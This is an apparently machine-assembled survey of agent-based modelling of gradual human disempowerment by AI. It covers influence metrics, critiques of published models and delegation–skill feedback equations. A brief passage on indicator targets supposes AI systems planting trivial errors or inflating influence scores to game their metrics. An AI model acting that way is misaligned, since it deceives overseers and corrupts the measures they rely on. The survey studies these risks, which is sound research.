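# Agent-based simulation of how AI could slowly reduce human influence

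## The loss of human influence and the case for simulating it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. It differs from the older worry in AI safety that a very capable system will seize control quickly. Agent-based models are one way to study such a slow and complex process. They are computer simulations in which many individual agents follow their own rules or goals, and their interactions produce the large-scale outcome.

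Human influence here means how much outcomes would change if people wanted or did something different. For example, a city council might vote on every plan its software proposes and never reject one. The council still has influence if its members changing their minds would change the plan, but it has none if the plan would go ahead regardless. Measuring influence is a separate problem, but this definition already distinguishes it from wealth, comfort and the formal right to vote.

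### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the hypothesis that AI could gradually reduce human influence. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers, and cultures need people to make them and pass them on, so all of them have reasons to keep people reasonably well off even when nobody directs them to. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version, argues that AI can weaken both the control and the dependence. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes.

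Humans could lose influence without any AI system seeking power. Managers and officials hand work to machines because the machines do it better or more cheaply, and those who refuse lose ground to rivals. Losses in one domain also spread to others. People whose wages are falling might turn to the state for protection, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their gains on shaping policy and public opinion, and favourable policy brings them further gains. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

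People often delegate tasks while keeping the means to change the terms, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could end or permanently sideline humanity, therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost the practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, instead distinguishes disempowerment in a particular situation from the structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. The early decades of a simulation should therefore contain many such mixed teams, with a delegation level (the share of tasks handed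 to AI) between 0 and 1.

The loss of human influence can be relative or absolute, and arguments about gradual disempowerment often confuse the two. Income is the simplest case. If total output is *Y* and people receive a share *s* of it, their income is *H* = *sY*. A relative loss is a fall in *s*, and an absolute loss is a fall in *H*. Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the human share drops from 60 to 12 per cent. Human income then doubles from 60 to 120, despite the large relative loss. If the share dropped to 3 per cent instead, human income would fall to 30, which is an absolute loss as well.

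A common objection to the hypothesis is that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond Douglas, 2025), a list of follow-up work by one of Kulveit's co-authors, records this objection. It may well be right about income for a long time, but people could be richer than ever and still unable to change where society is heading. A relative loss can also become an absolute one. Human life takes land, energy and other resources that are substantial on a global scale, and people with a small enough share of total wealth may not be able to outbid other users for them.

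A more serious criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the risk and none that hinders it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might fail to because pressure in each domain weakens resistance in the others. But neither side gives numbers, and their disagreement is about magnitudes. Suppose that every percentage point of lost influence leads, through the other domains, to a further *r* points. One initial point then grows to 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. The total is two points if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loss continues until no influence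 remains. Strikes, regulation and consumer refusal all push *r* down. People build simulations to examine questions such as whether these forces push *r* below 1, in which countries and for how long.

### Agents, rules and runs

Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe the method as a way to study social phenomena by representing the behaviour of individuals. In a small invented example, the agents are 1,000 firms. Each firm has a state, made up of its cash, staff and delegation level, and a rule that raises the delegation level by 0.05 if AI would have done last month's work for less than the staff cost. The firms share an environment, which includes the going wage, the price of AI services and the network of who supplies whom. At each monthly step, the computer applies the rule to the firms in some order, adjusts wages and prices, and stores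 the result. After 240 steps it has produced a twenty-year history, called a run.

Most models include chance, for example in which firms meet which suppliers. The computer generates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same history. Axtell and Farmer therefore treat each run as a small theorem that if agents begin in states *S* and follow behaviours *B*, then after *N* interactions they will be in states *S*′. A single run proves that those assumptions are sufficient for that result but very little about neighbouring assumptions, so modellers repeat the exercise with many seeds and parameter values and compare the spread of outcomes. No line in the program sets the final level of delegation across the economy, so the modeller has to run the program to find it.

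The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which he worked out with two kinds of coin on a chessboard before anyone programmed it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), members of two recognisable groups choose where to live, and each defines its neighbourhood by its own location. In the version that Axtell and Farmer present, equal numbers of red and blue agents occupy a grid of 50 by 50 squares. An agent is content if at least three of its eight immediate neighbours share its colour, so every agent is happy to be in a local minority. Agents who are not content move to a square where they would be. When a red agent leaves a mixed area, each of its red neighbours has one fewer red neighbour, and some fall below three and leave too. Its arrival elsewhere makes the reds already there less likely to leave. The grid ends up highly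 segregated, although no agent wanted that.

In the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, likewise, individually reasonable decisions to delegate add up to a result that nobody chose. Schelling used the models in *Models of Segregation* (1969) to clarify how much anyone can infer about individual preferences from a segregated outcome, and the same caution applies here. If people do lose influence, the loss will not in itself be evidence that they wished to give it up or that any AI system set out to take it. Schelling showed that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it, a limit that the model's fame tends to obscure. A notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model but adds that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America arose.

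### What the method buys, and at what price

The usual alternative to agent-based simulation is a set of equations for aggregates such as total output, the average wage or the labour share, which is the fraction of total income paid for human work. These equations are easier to solve and understand, and for many questions they are the better tool. They typically describe one representative household or a few types, assume that everyone is equally likely to deal with everyone else, and solve for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has reason to change behaviour. All three simplifications suit this subject poorly. An average can hide the difference between people who own shares in AI companies and people who own nothing. Firms adopt AI partly because particular competitors and suppliers have done so, and the assumption of equal contact leaves out these network links. An equilibrium is an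 end state, but much of the concern is about how society gets there, including how long people could still have reversed course and what removed that option.

The number of agents also matters. Axtell and Farmer point out that the largest firm might have 100 members in a model with 10,000 agents, but 10,000 members in a model with a million. Firms that large change the economy, so anyone studying the concentration of power needs the larger model.

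However, the modeller freely chooses what each agent knows, what it wants, whom it meets and in which order the computer updates it, and any of these choices can alter the result. Some parameters come from data or experience, but Axtell and Farmer admit that modellers simply invent others and adjust them until the model produces the pattern they wanted. Exploring the alternatives takes a lot of computation. Ten parameters with five possible values each make almost ten million combinations, and running each combination with a hundred random seeds takes nearly a billion runs. Even with perfect knowledge of the code, it is often hard to explain why a given outcome occurred.

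Rule-based agents follow equations or if-then rules written by the modeller, such as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". They need so little computing power that modellers can run millions of them, and anyone can read the rules. They can also be surprisingly informative about mixed populations of humans and AI systems. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for such societies, reports experiments in which a few bots behaving at random improved coordination among people on a network, and models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate stabilises cooperation among the rest. However, a rule-based agent can do only what its modeller provided for. Existing models also tend to treat artificial agents as independent of one another, although a single company may own thousands of them.

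To get a language-model agent's decisions, the modeller prompts a large language model, usually with a memory and a set of allowed actions, instead of writing a decision rule. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) describes such agents as ones that reason, act, remember and interact with their surroundings. They can negotiate, draft a law or react to a rumour even if nobody foresaw that they would. Modellers use them either as stand-ins for people or as the AI systems whose spread is under study. The second role does not require assuming that a language model resembles a human being. In both roles, the agents have knowledge and values from their training, which the modeller did not choose and can only partly inspect.

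### What a model is for

How much evidence a model needs depends on what its builder claims for it. Prediction needs the most. The modeller must correctly anticipate data that were unknown when the model was built, and must do so repeatedly, since a good fit to known data may only be the result of adjusting the model. An explanation is a claim that a certain chain of causes could have produced an observed pattern. It needs mechanisms that plausibly exist, a match with several patterns at once, and some effort to rule out rival mechanisms that would fit equally well. Exploration examines the assumptions themselves and how they behave in combination. It needs no data, but it does need a wide search through parameter values and honest attempts to break the finding. An illustration needs only one clear case, because it shows that something can happen, not how likely it is. Schelling's model is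 an illustration in this sense when applied to segregation in American cities.

Readers do not always respect these differences. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome, an association concerned with long-term global problems, published a model of the world economy in which growth ended in a collapse of population. The model had no prices and no innovation, and the group described its curves as indications of behavioural tendencies, but many people took them as forecasts and critics attacked them as such. Simulations of gradual disempowerment could be misread in the same way. No society has been through the process, so nobody can yet test a prediction of the whole of it. Modellers can try to explain the parts already under way, such as the adoption of AI by firms, but they can only explore or illustrate the rest.

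### Calls for simulation, and how little exists

Some researchers think this is reason enough to begin. Douglas includes "Simulating entire civilizations" among his suggested projects, arguing that experiments with hundreds of interacting agents had become possible by May 2025. He wants to know how ideas spread through groups of AIs, which ideas these groups select for, and how well they escape bad but stable arrangements. He also asks for software that would make the experiments very easy to run.

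Some months before Kulveit and colleagues published, Soto (2024) made a broader case in *The need for multi-agent experiments*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post covers failures among many AI systems in general. Soto argues that society will first introduce agents with certain properties into certain positions, that those agents will then interact with each other and with everything else, and that safety research has concentrated on the first step and neglected the second. He proposes using large populations of AI agents to test which audits, negotiation procedures and forms of government prevent outcomes such as a concentration of power, since mathematical analysis could miss effects that appear only at scale.

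Soto acknowledges that computing costs limit researchers to a small sample of starting conditions, that realism may require giving agents access to the real internet, and that the results of short laboratory experiments may not carry over to long-run events outside the lab. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further on the last point, arguing that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world, and that researchers would do better to study specific properties of agents. Soto had conceded that the agents of 2024 were not good enough to give the signal he wanted, but argued for developing methods early. That is a reasonable argument for running the experiments, but it gives little reason to rely on their results. Han and colleagues likewise list the link between short behavioural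 experiments and long-run dynamics as an open question.

Very few models so far join economy, state and culture in the way the hypothesis requires. In 1992 a science journalist thought that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute were close to building "economies under glass", but Axtell and Farmer note that this has not happened. An economy would also be only one of the three parts. The article "Do AI Agents Trump Human Agency?" is based on one of the few models that bear directly on human agency. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, by the same author, explains that the original aim was only to model how AI-like agents cooperate, compete and adapt under stress, and that the question of human freedom came up once the results were in.

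Most other work studies one link in the argument and holds the rest constant, sometimes including the very thing in dispute. Critics of the hypothesis often reply that property rights and similar foundations will last and preserve human influence. Douglas expects that by default they will not, and complains that many existing models treat them as fixed. He would like models in which property, currency, legal rights and even human preferences can change.

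## How human influence is measured in a model

A simulation can show a loss of human influence only if it calculates influence. If it calculates only wages, output or cooperation, readers have to guess how much influence people still have. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, argues that agency is the right concept for studying what generative AI does to society, but that both the theory of agency and its use in agent-based models need to advance first. In the meantime, modellers can choose among several partial measures and can also test influence directly by changing what the simulated people want.

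### Partial measures

The labour share is the easiest measure to obtain, because economists already track it. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. The labour share shows how much production depends on human work, and therefore roughly how much a strike would disrupt it. It leaves out government payments and income from property. It also doesn't measure who makes decisions, so the wages of well-paid staff who spend the day carrying out a program's instructions count in full.

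The share of wealth that people own matters more once wages are small, since wealth lets people bid for land and energy. But owners do not always control what they own, or benefit when the economy changes. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of English aristocrats, who had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The measure is also uninformative in a model where only people can own things, because the human share of wealth is then always 100 per cent, even if a few people own everything.

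A modeller can instead count the share of decisions that people make. This measures delegation directly, provided that decisions are weighted by their stakes, so that a thousand lunch orders do not outweigh one decision about a power station. However, it treats every delegated decision as a loss of influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, criticises many proposed metrics for this, arguing that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. *Who's in Charge?* likewise separates deference to an AI system from disempowerment. The count also overstates human influence when it includes decisions that people merely sign off on.

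Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, look at groups of decision-makers rather than single decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if it would lose that ability without any one of them. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. On a committee of three people and two AI systems that votes by majority, the people can settle any vote if they agree. If an AI system replaces one of the people, the AI systems gain that ability and the people lose it, although the human share of votes has only dropped from 60 to 40 per cent. Coalition metrics reveal this shift, but they reveal less if AI systems decide which options reach the committee, because even five people choosing from a program's shortlist would still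 make all the final decisions. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control and treat it as a separate route to the loss of agency.

The success rate of human challenges to AI decisions measures how often objections work, but it can mislead because people choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose they contest 1,000 decisions in one year and win 300, and ten years later contest 20 and win 12. The success rate has doubled from 30 to 60 per cent, while the number of corrections has fallen by 96 per cent. In a simulation, the modeller can avoid this problem by picking decisions at random, making a simulated person object to each and counting the reversals. The forum post suggests a similar test for real overseers, in which they are sent cases they ought to flag to see whether they do. One reply points out that such a test would miss institutional failures, since an organisation may identify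 a problem correctly and then respond slowly, or not at all because it fears liability.

None of the measures so far shows whether people could take back the work they have delegated. To test this, the modeller saves the state of a run at a chosen year, makes people try to take the work back, and records whether they succeed, how long it takes and what it costs. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that real organisations assess the same capacity, which depends on keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. The score has to include the cost, because a country that could resume running its own power grid only by giving up 40 per cent of its income probably could not do so in practice. This measure of reversibility also depends heavily on how quickly the modeller assumes that people lose and regain skills, and it gives little indication of how much influence people have while the work remains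 delegated.

### Changing what people want and running history again

The most direct measure applies the definition of human influence literally. Nobody can rerun a real society to find out, but a modeller can rerun a simulated one. The modeller runs the model once as it stands, then changes what the simulated people want by a known amount, reruns it with the same seeds and compares the outcomes. If *p* is the original preference, *d* the change in it and *Y* the outcome in a chosen later year, then

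influence = [*Y*(*p* + *d*) − *Y*(*p*)] / *d*

averaged over many seeds. If both quantities are shares of spending, a score of 1 means that the outcome moved as far as people's wishes did, and 0 means that their wishes made no difference. A negative score means that the outcome moved the wrong way.

Using the same seeds gives both histories the same random events, so that the difference between them comes from the preferences. However, if each history draws all its random numbers from a single stream, one extra purchase early in the second history can use up a number that the first used for something else, and every later event then gets a different number. Giving each agent or process its own stream largely avoids the problem.

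The following invented economy shows why income is a poor substitute for this measure. At first, people direct more spending than they earn because they also manage the budgets of firms and governments. Later, AI systems manage most of those budgets. In both periods, people move a tenth of the spending they direct from one kind of product to another.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
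| Human share of income | 60% | 10% |
| Human income | 60 | 100 |
| Share of spending that people direct | 90% | 15% |
| Share of demand moved by shifting a tenth of it | 9% | 1.5% |
| Influence score | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The influence score is the percentage change in demand divided by the 10 per cent change in human preferences that produced it. The score has fallen by five sixths, although human income has risen by two thirds. The change in preferences first redirected 9 per cent of an output of 100, or 9 units, and now redirects 1.5 per cent of an output of 1,000, or 15 units. People can therefore redirect more goods than before, even though their smaller share gives them far less say over the direction of the economy as a whole. The number of units is the more useful measure for judging whether people can still feed and house themselves.

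The table shows only the immediate effect. In a full simulation, firms would react over the following years, perhaps by building new factories for the favoured product, which would raise the score, or by advertising the old one until people returned to it. A modeller can isolate such persuasion by running the experiment twice, once letting people's wishes evolve freely after the initial change and once holding them at the new value. If outcomes move much further when the wishes are held fixed, other forces in the model have been pushing those wishes back towards what they were.

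*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment that offers a way to observe a similar pull among real people. People and AI agents agreed on a shared description. The researchers represented the wording as points in a space where similar expressions lie close together, and measured how far people moved towards the agents and the agents towards people as the proportion of agents varied. This movement is only one part of cultural influence. A person who moves towards an agent's wording may have been manipulated, or may simply have found the agent's description better.

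The result can also depend on whose wishes the test alters and by how much. One voter's change of mind almost never alters an election, but a change of mind by a third of the electorate often does, so a score for single individuals would make democracy seem to give people no influence. A score for everybody at once can err the other way, staying high when only the owners of a few AI companies still have influence. Running the test separately for owners, workers and people without jobs would expose the difference. The size of the change matters because a shift in opinion may have no effect until it is large enough to bring down a government.

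### Authority, welfare and what people can guarantee

The modeller writes formal authority into the rules, such as who may vote or veto, whereas influence is a result of the run. The sociologist James Coleman drew a similar distinction in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), observing that analysing the power given by rules does not provide a basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input. Duvenaud gives the example of a monarch who began with absolute power and ended as a figurehead with very little freedom to act. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a whole electorate in that position, still voting while the important decisions no longer depend on the result.

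Welfare also differs from influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), which analyses an AI system that can only give advice, sets out conditions that a measure of power should meet. One is that it must measure the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes happen to be. People may be very well off, with a machine meeting their every need, and still have no power. Another condition is that the AI system's measured power must be exactly zero when its messages have no effect. Modellers could test any measure of human influence in a similar way, by disconnecting people's preferences from the rest of the program and checking whether the score drops to zero. The labour share would fail this test because people could still earn wages when their preferences had no effect.

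Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. For any given set of goals, this is the best result that the person's own strategy can secure when the adviser chooses the messages that are worst for them. The definition follows a republican idea of freedom, according to which people subject to someone's arbitrary will are unfree even if that will is never exercised. It also exposes a weakness in the rerun measure. Suppose an AI system controls everything and, for now, does whatever most people want. If their wishes changed, the outcome would change too, so the rerun measure would give human influence the highest score, even though people depend entirely on the system continuing to do what they want.

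Calculating the guarantee in a simulated society would require searching for the most damaging behaviour open to the AI systems, which takes far more computation than a pair of reruns. The guarantee also does not always show who has more power. Oberman compares someone who is wealthy but housebound with someone who is poor but mobile. Each can secure things the other cannot, so deciding who is more powerful requires a judgement about which goals count. Still, a model that reports only the rerun score cannot distinguish self-government from benevolent rule, which is a serious gap when the hypothesis is about permanent loss of influence.

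A third approach, from work on AI assistants, measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) applies it to bystanders and defines empowerment as *I*(*A*; *S*), the mutual information between a person's actions *A* over several steps and the state *S* of the world afterwards. Someone who is equally likely to choose any of four actions, each leading to a different state, has two bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same state, the person has zero bits.

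Yang and colleagues simulated a user and a bystander moving around a grid towards their own goals while an assistant shifted boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and how often the bystander lost empowerment varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. These results are good evidence that helping one person can unintentionally reduce another's control, but they are not evidence about societies. The simulated bystanders also followed fixed policies, so they could not learn to resist.

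Mutual information also does not account for whether people understand what their actions will do. The post on measuring disempowerment gives the example of an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Every button changes the world, so empowerment could be enormous, but the holder cannot choose a button to bring about a particular outcome. The rerun measure compares outcomes with people's wishes, which is closer to what people normally mean by influence.

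### A formula that assumes its result, and a society without people

Two publications from 2025 draw conclusions about human power or agency that their measures cannot support. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, offers an explicit formula. It defines human economic power as the human share of all labour income, where AI systems also count as labour:

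*P* = *wL* / (*wL* + *vM*)

Here *w* and *L* are the human wage and the amount of human labour, *v* and *M* are the same quantities for AI, and *L* + *M* = 1. Stiefenhofer sets the human wage to fall exponentially from 1 as AI labour grows, with *w* = e^(−*λM*). The AI wage rises towards a ceiling *c*, with *v* = *c*(1 − e^(−*λM*)). The paper concludes that human economic power collapses and calls the transition a mathematical inevitability.

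That collapse comes from the assumed wage curve, not from the paper's model of production. The production model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The paper assumes that each unit of an input is paid what one more unit would add to output, so each input's total pay is a constant fraction of output, equal to its exponent. If human labour has exponent *a* and AI labour has exponent *b*, then *P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), however much AI labour there is. Human power could fall in this model only if the exponents shifted in favour of AI, which would be a further assumption.

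The formula also gives misleading results in the future that the paper expects. Stiefenhofer thinks that the AI wage ceiling, *c*, will typically approach zero. With *λ* = 3 and AI doing 90 per cent of the work, total human pay is less than 1 per cent of its starting level. The formula then puts human economic power at about 0.8 per cent if *c* is 1, but at 89 per cent if *c* is 0.001. People earn the same in both cases, and appear powerful in the second only because AI is cheap. The formula also omits income from capital, even though the paper argues that economic power will pass to the owners of AI capital, who are people too. The analysis contains no agents and models no choices, so it illustrates an assumed decline rather than simulating one.

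Monasterio Astobiza (2025), in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, ran an agent-based model for 157,097 iterations with four types of agent: cooperators, defectors, super-reciprocators (who amplify cooperation) and free riders. The model had twelve metrics, including environmental stress and alignment, which here means how closely the agents' behaviour converged on common goals. Sparse populations reached a strong consensus, while dense ones fragmented. Cooperation lasted only when resource availability reached 6 on the model's scale, and alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 throughout.

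All four types represent artificial agents, so the simulated society has no people in it. This means nobody can change a human preference in the model and see whether the outcome follows. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, the author's own account of the model, nevertheless finds a pattern in the results suggesting that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimisation. It argues by analogy that, just as convergence made the simulated agents less diverse, software that screens job applicants may squeeze out varied human judgement. That may be true of hiring software, but the evidence would have to come from studies of hiring. The analogy is also strained because the alignment score hardly moves, which makes it weak evidence of growing conformity.

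The model could be extended to address the subject of its title. It would need some agents that represent people with their own wishes, and AI agents that take over some of those people's decisions. The modeller would then change the wishes and rerun the model to see whether the outcome changes. The current model is a study of cooperation among rule-based agents, and its results about density and resources should be judged as such.

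### Indicators for the real world

Governments cannot rerun history, so they need indicators they can observe. Kulveit and colleagues propose many. Their economic indicators include AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content people create and how common close relationships with AI systems become. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms. Only the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes close to influence itself, and it is the hardest to measure. Most of the others record how widely institutions use AI, and the post on measuring disempowerment suggests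 supplementing these figures with interviews and other studies of the people involved.

Combining indicators into a single number can hide a decline in one of them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted sum of four scores. They measure how much popular culture people produce, how much of its selection and distribution they decide, how much they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-generated and AI-curated culture is. With equal weights, the index stays the same if the production score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the diversity score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so more varied AI culture would offset a halving of the human contribution. The proposal also lets each jurisdiction set the weights to suit its priorities, which makes comparisons between countries hard to interpret.

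*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a compound measure of how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. This could show a company gaining power at the public's expense, which an average for all humanity would hide. The Gradual Disempowerment Index, which Duvenaud pointed to in 2025 as an emerging project, has the broadest aim, which is to track how much agency people are actually losing over time. It does not appear to have published a method or any figures, so nobody can yet assess it.

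Simulations could help sort good indicators of human influence from bad ones. A modeller can calculate both a proposed indicator and the rerun measure in the same runs, then check whether the indicator falls when influence does or, preferably, before. If an indicator fails this test even in a simplified simulation, there is little reason to trust it in a real society.

An indicator that passes that test would still be unsafe as a target. A company that must keep people in 80 per cent of its decisions can hire staff to press "approve". An AI system rewarded for losing human challenges can plant trivial errors for people to correct, and one rewarded for a high rerun score could exaggerate the effect of people's every passing whim. The post on measuring disempowerment likewise warns that formal measures of empowerment may be useful for tracking without being suitable goals for an AI agent. Modellers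 can study this by rewarding some of the simulated firms or AI systems for raising the indicator and checking whether it still tracks the influence it was meant to measure.

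## The feedback between delegation and human skill

Whether people could take back the work they have delegated depends on how quickly they lose and regain skills. Several models from 2026 represent this as a feedback loop. When an AI system does a task better than a person, the person delegates more of it, gets less practice, and becomes worse at it. The AI system then looks even better by comparison, so the person delegates still more. A junior lawyer who lets a program draft her contracts may find after two years that her own drafts are clearly worse than the program's, partly because she stopped writing them.

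The feedback can also preserve skill. Someone who practises enough to outperform the AI system has little reason to use it, and therefore keeps practising. Modellers want to know who loses skill and who keeps it, how sharply the two groups are divided, and whether people who lose skill can regain it. Their models track human skill or capacity, which contributes to human influence but is not the same thing.

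### Two equations and a boundary

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a single learner who faces a long series of similar tasks. Write *H* for the learner's skill, *D* for the delegation level and *K* for the skill of the AI system, all between 0 and 1. Two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change:

d*H*/d*t* = *H*(1 − *H*)[(1 − *D*)(1 − *H*) − *bDH*]

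d*D*/d*t* = *cD*(1 − *D*)[(1 − *H*)² − (1 − *K*)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − *D*)(1 − *H*) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the learner still does and with the room left for improvement. The term *bDH* represents forgetting, which grows with delegation and with existing skill, and *b* sets its strength. In the delegation equation, (1 − *H*)² is the expected error of the learner's own work and (1 − *K*)² is the AI system's. Delegation rises when the learner's expected error is larger than the AI system's and falls when it is smaller, at a speed set by *c*. The factors *H*(1 − *H*) and *D*(1 − *D*) slow all change near 0 and 1, which keeps *H* and *D* between those values.

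Suppose first that an employer fixes the delegation level, so that only skill can change. Skill then settles at (1 − *D*)/(1 − *D* + *bD*) wherever it started. With *b* = 2, a learner who always delegates half of the tasks ends up with a skill of one third. The final skill level falls smoothly as delegation increases, without any sudden drop.

Once delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the learner has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a point where learning exactly balances forgetting and the learner is exactly as good as the AI system:

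*H* = *K* and *D* = (1 − *K*)/(1 − *K* + *bK*)

With *b* = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, this dividing point lies at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.5/1.5, or one third. With an AI skill of 0.8, it lies at skill 0.8 and delegation 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. A learner could in principle stay there forever, but almost any disturbance would send them towards one of the stable outcomes.

The ridge is a curve through the dividing point, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that it never slopes downwards as skill increases. A learner whose delegation starts below the curve ends up fully skilled, while one who starts above it ends up fully dependent. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to an outcome its basin. Beginners are most at risk of dependence because near zero skill even a little delegation puts them above the curve, but an expert who delegates heavily enough can be above it too.

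Near the curve, small differences in starting point lead to large differences in outcome. For example, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, two people with a skill of 0.4 use an AI system with a skill of 0.5. One starts by delegating 20 per cent of tasks and the other 30 per cent. Both delegate more at first because the AI system is more skilled, but they still learn from the tasks they keep. The first person's skill passes 0.5 when delegation has reached about a quarter of tasks, after which delegation falls and skill keeps rising. The second person's skill peaks at about 0.44, still below the AI system's, and then declines towards zero.

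Better AI moves the curve down, so people who were previously safe can lose their skill. Someone with a skill of 0.6 who delegates a fifth of the work will become fully skilled if the AI system's skill is 0.5, but will lose the skill entirely if it is 0.8. If AI keeps improving, the same person could start on the safe side of the curve and end up on the other side without changing any habits.

### Where the good outcome comes from

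Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI system may get better results with it at first, but will eventually do worse than if it had never been available. Much of this result follows from assuming that a person who works alone always reaches perfect skill in the end, while the AI system's skill stays fixed below perfection. The eventual loss may also be small. With an AI skill of 0.8, a fully dependent person produces work with an expected error of 0.04, compared with 0.64 for a person who has a skill of 0.2 and works alone.

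When *K* reaches 1, meaning that the AI system is as good as a human can ever be, the skilled outcome no longer has a basin of attraction, and everyone who delegates at all drifts into dependence. In the model, people who delegate can therefore stay skilled only if they can outperform the AI system with practice, which is not possible for a growing number of tasks.

People still study chess, although programs have been far stronger than any human for decades. They enjoy playing, and tournaments forbid computer help. The delegation equation omits such motives because it compares only the quality of the results. Huang and Vishnoi consider an extension that adds a perceived penalty for delegating, which could stand for pride, a training rule or deliberate friction in the software. This has the same effect as reducing the AI system's skill. Adding a penalty of 0.21 to the system's error of 0.04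 gives 0.25, the error of a system with a skill of 0.5. The dividing point therefore moves from delegation 0.11 back to one third. A moderate penalty can undo the effect of a large improvement in AI if it applies before people have crossed the boundary.

A further extension lets people learn from the AI system's work while they delegate, so their skill no longer falls to zero in the dependent outcome. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, their skill settles at half the AI system's, or 0.4 when *K* is 0.8. Dependence remains a stable outcome, but people would know enough to follow much of what the system does. How far skill falls therefore depends on how people use AI, which the equations cannot determine.

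### A hundred agents and a sudden drop

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add two features, social pressure and a small ability to learn from nothing. Their equations, with the same meanings for *H*, *D* and *K*, are:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*M*

Here *α* is the learning rate, *β* the forgetting rate, *γ* the sensitivity to the gap between AI and human performance, and *δ* the strength of social pressure. *M* is the population's average delegation level. When most colleagues use AI, even a person who is slightly better than the AI system delegates more. The constant *ε*, which Park and colleagues set to 0.01, allows some learning when skill is zero. They chose forgetting rates that reproduce reported skill losses in fields such as medicine and aviation.

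These equations describe a population of identical average people. Park and colleagues also built an agent-based version with 100 agents, each with its own skill and delegation level. At every step, an agent delegates with a probability equal to its delegation level. If it delegates, it forgets a little, and if it does the work itself, it learns a little. It then adjusts its delegation level according to its own gap with the AI system and the average delegation of the others. Small random shocks affect both skill and delegation level. The agents start with a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation level of about 0.1. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the reported skill is the average over the last 20. Most experiments use 30 to 50 runs for every combination of parameters.

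As a result, mean human skill stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, then drops steeply to 0.594 at a capability of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the tipping point at about 0.85, where skill falls fastest as capability rises.

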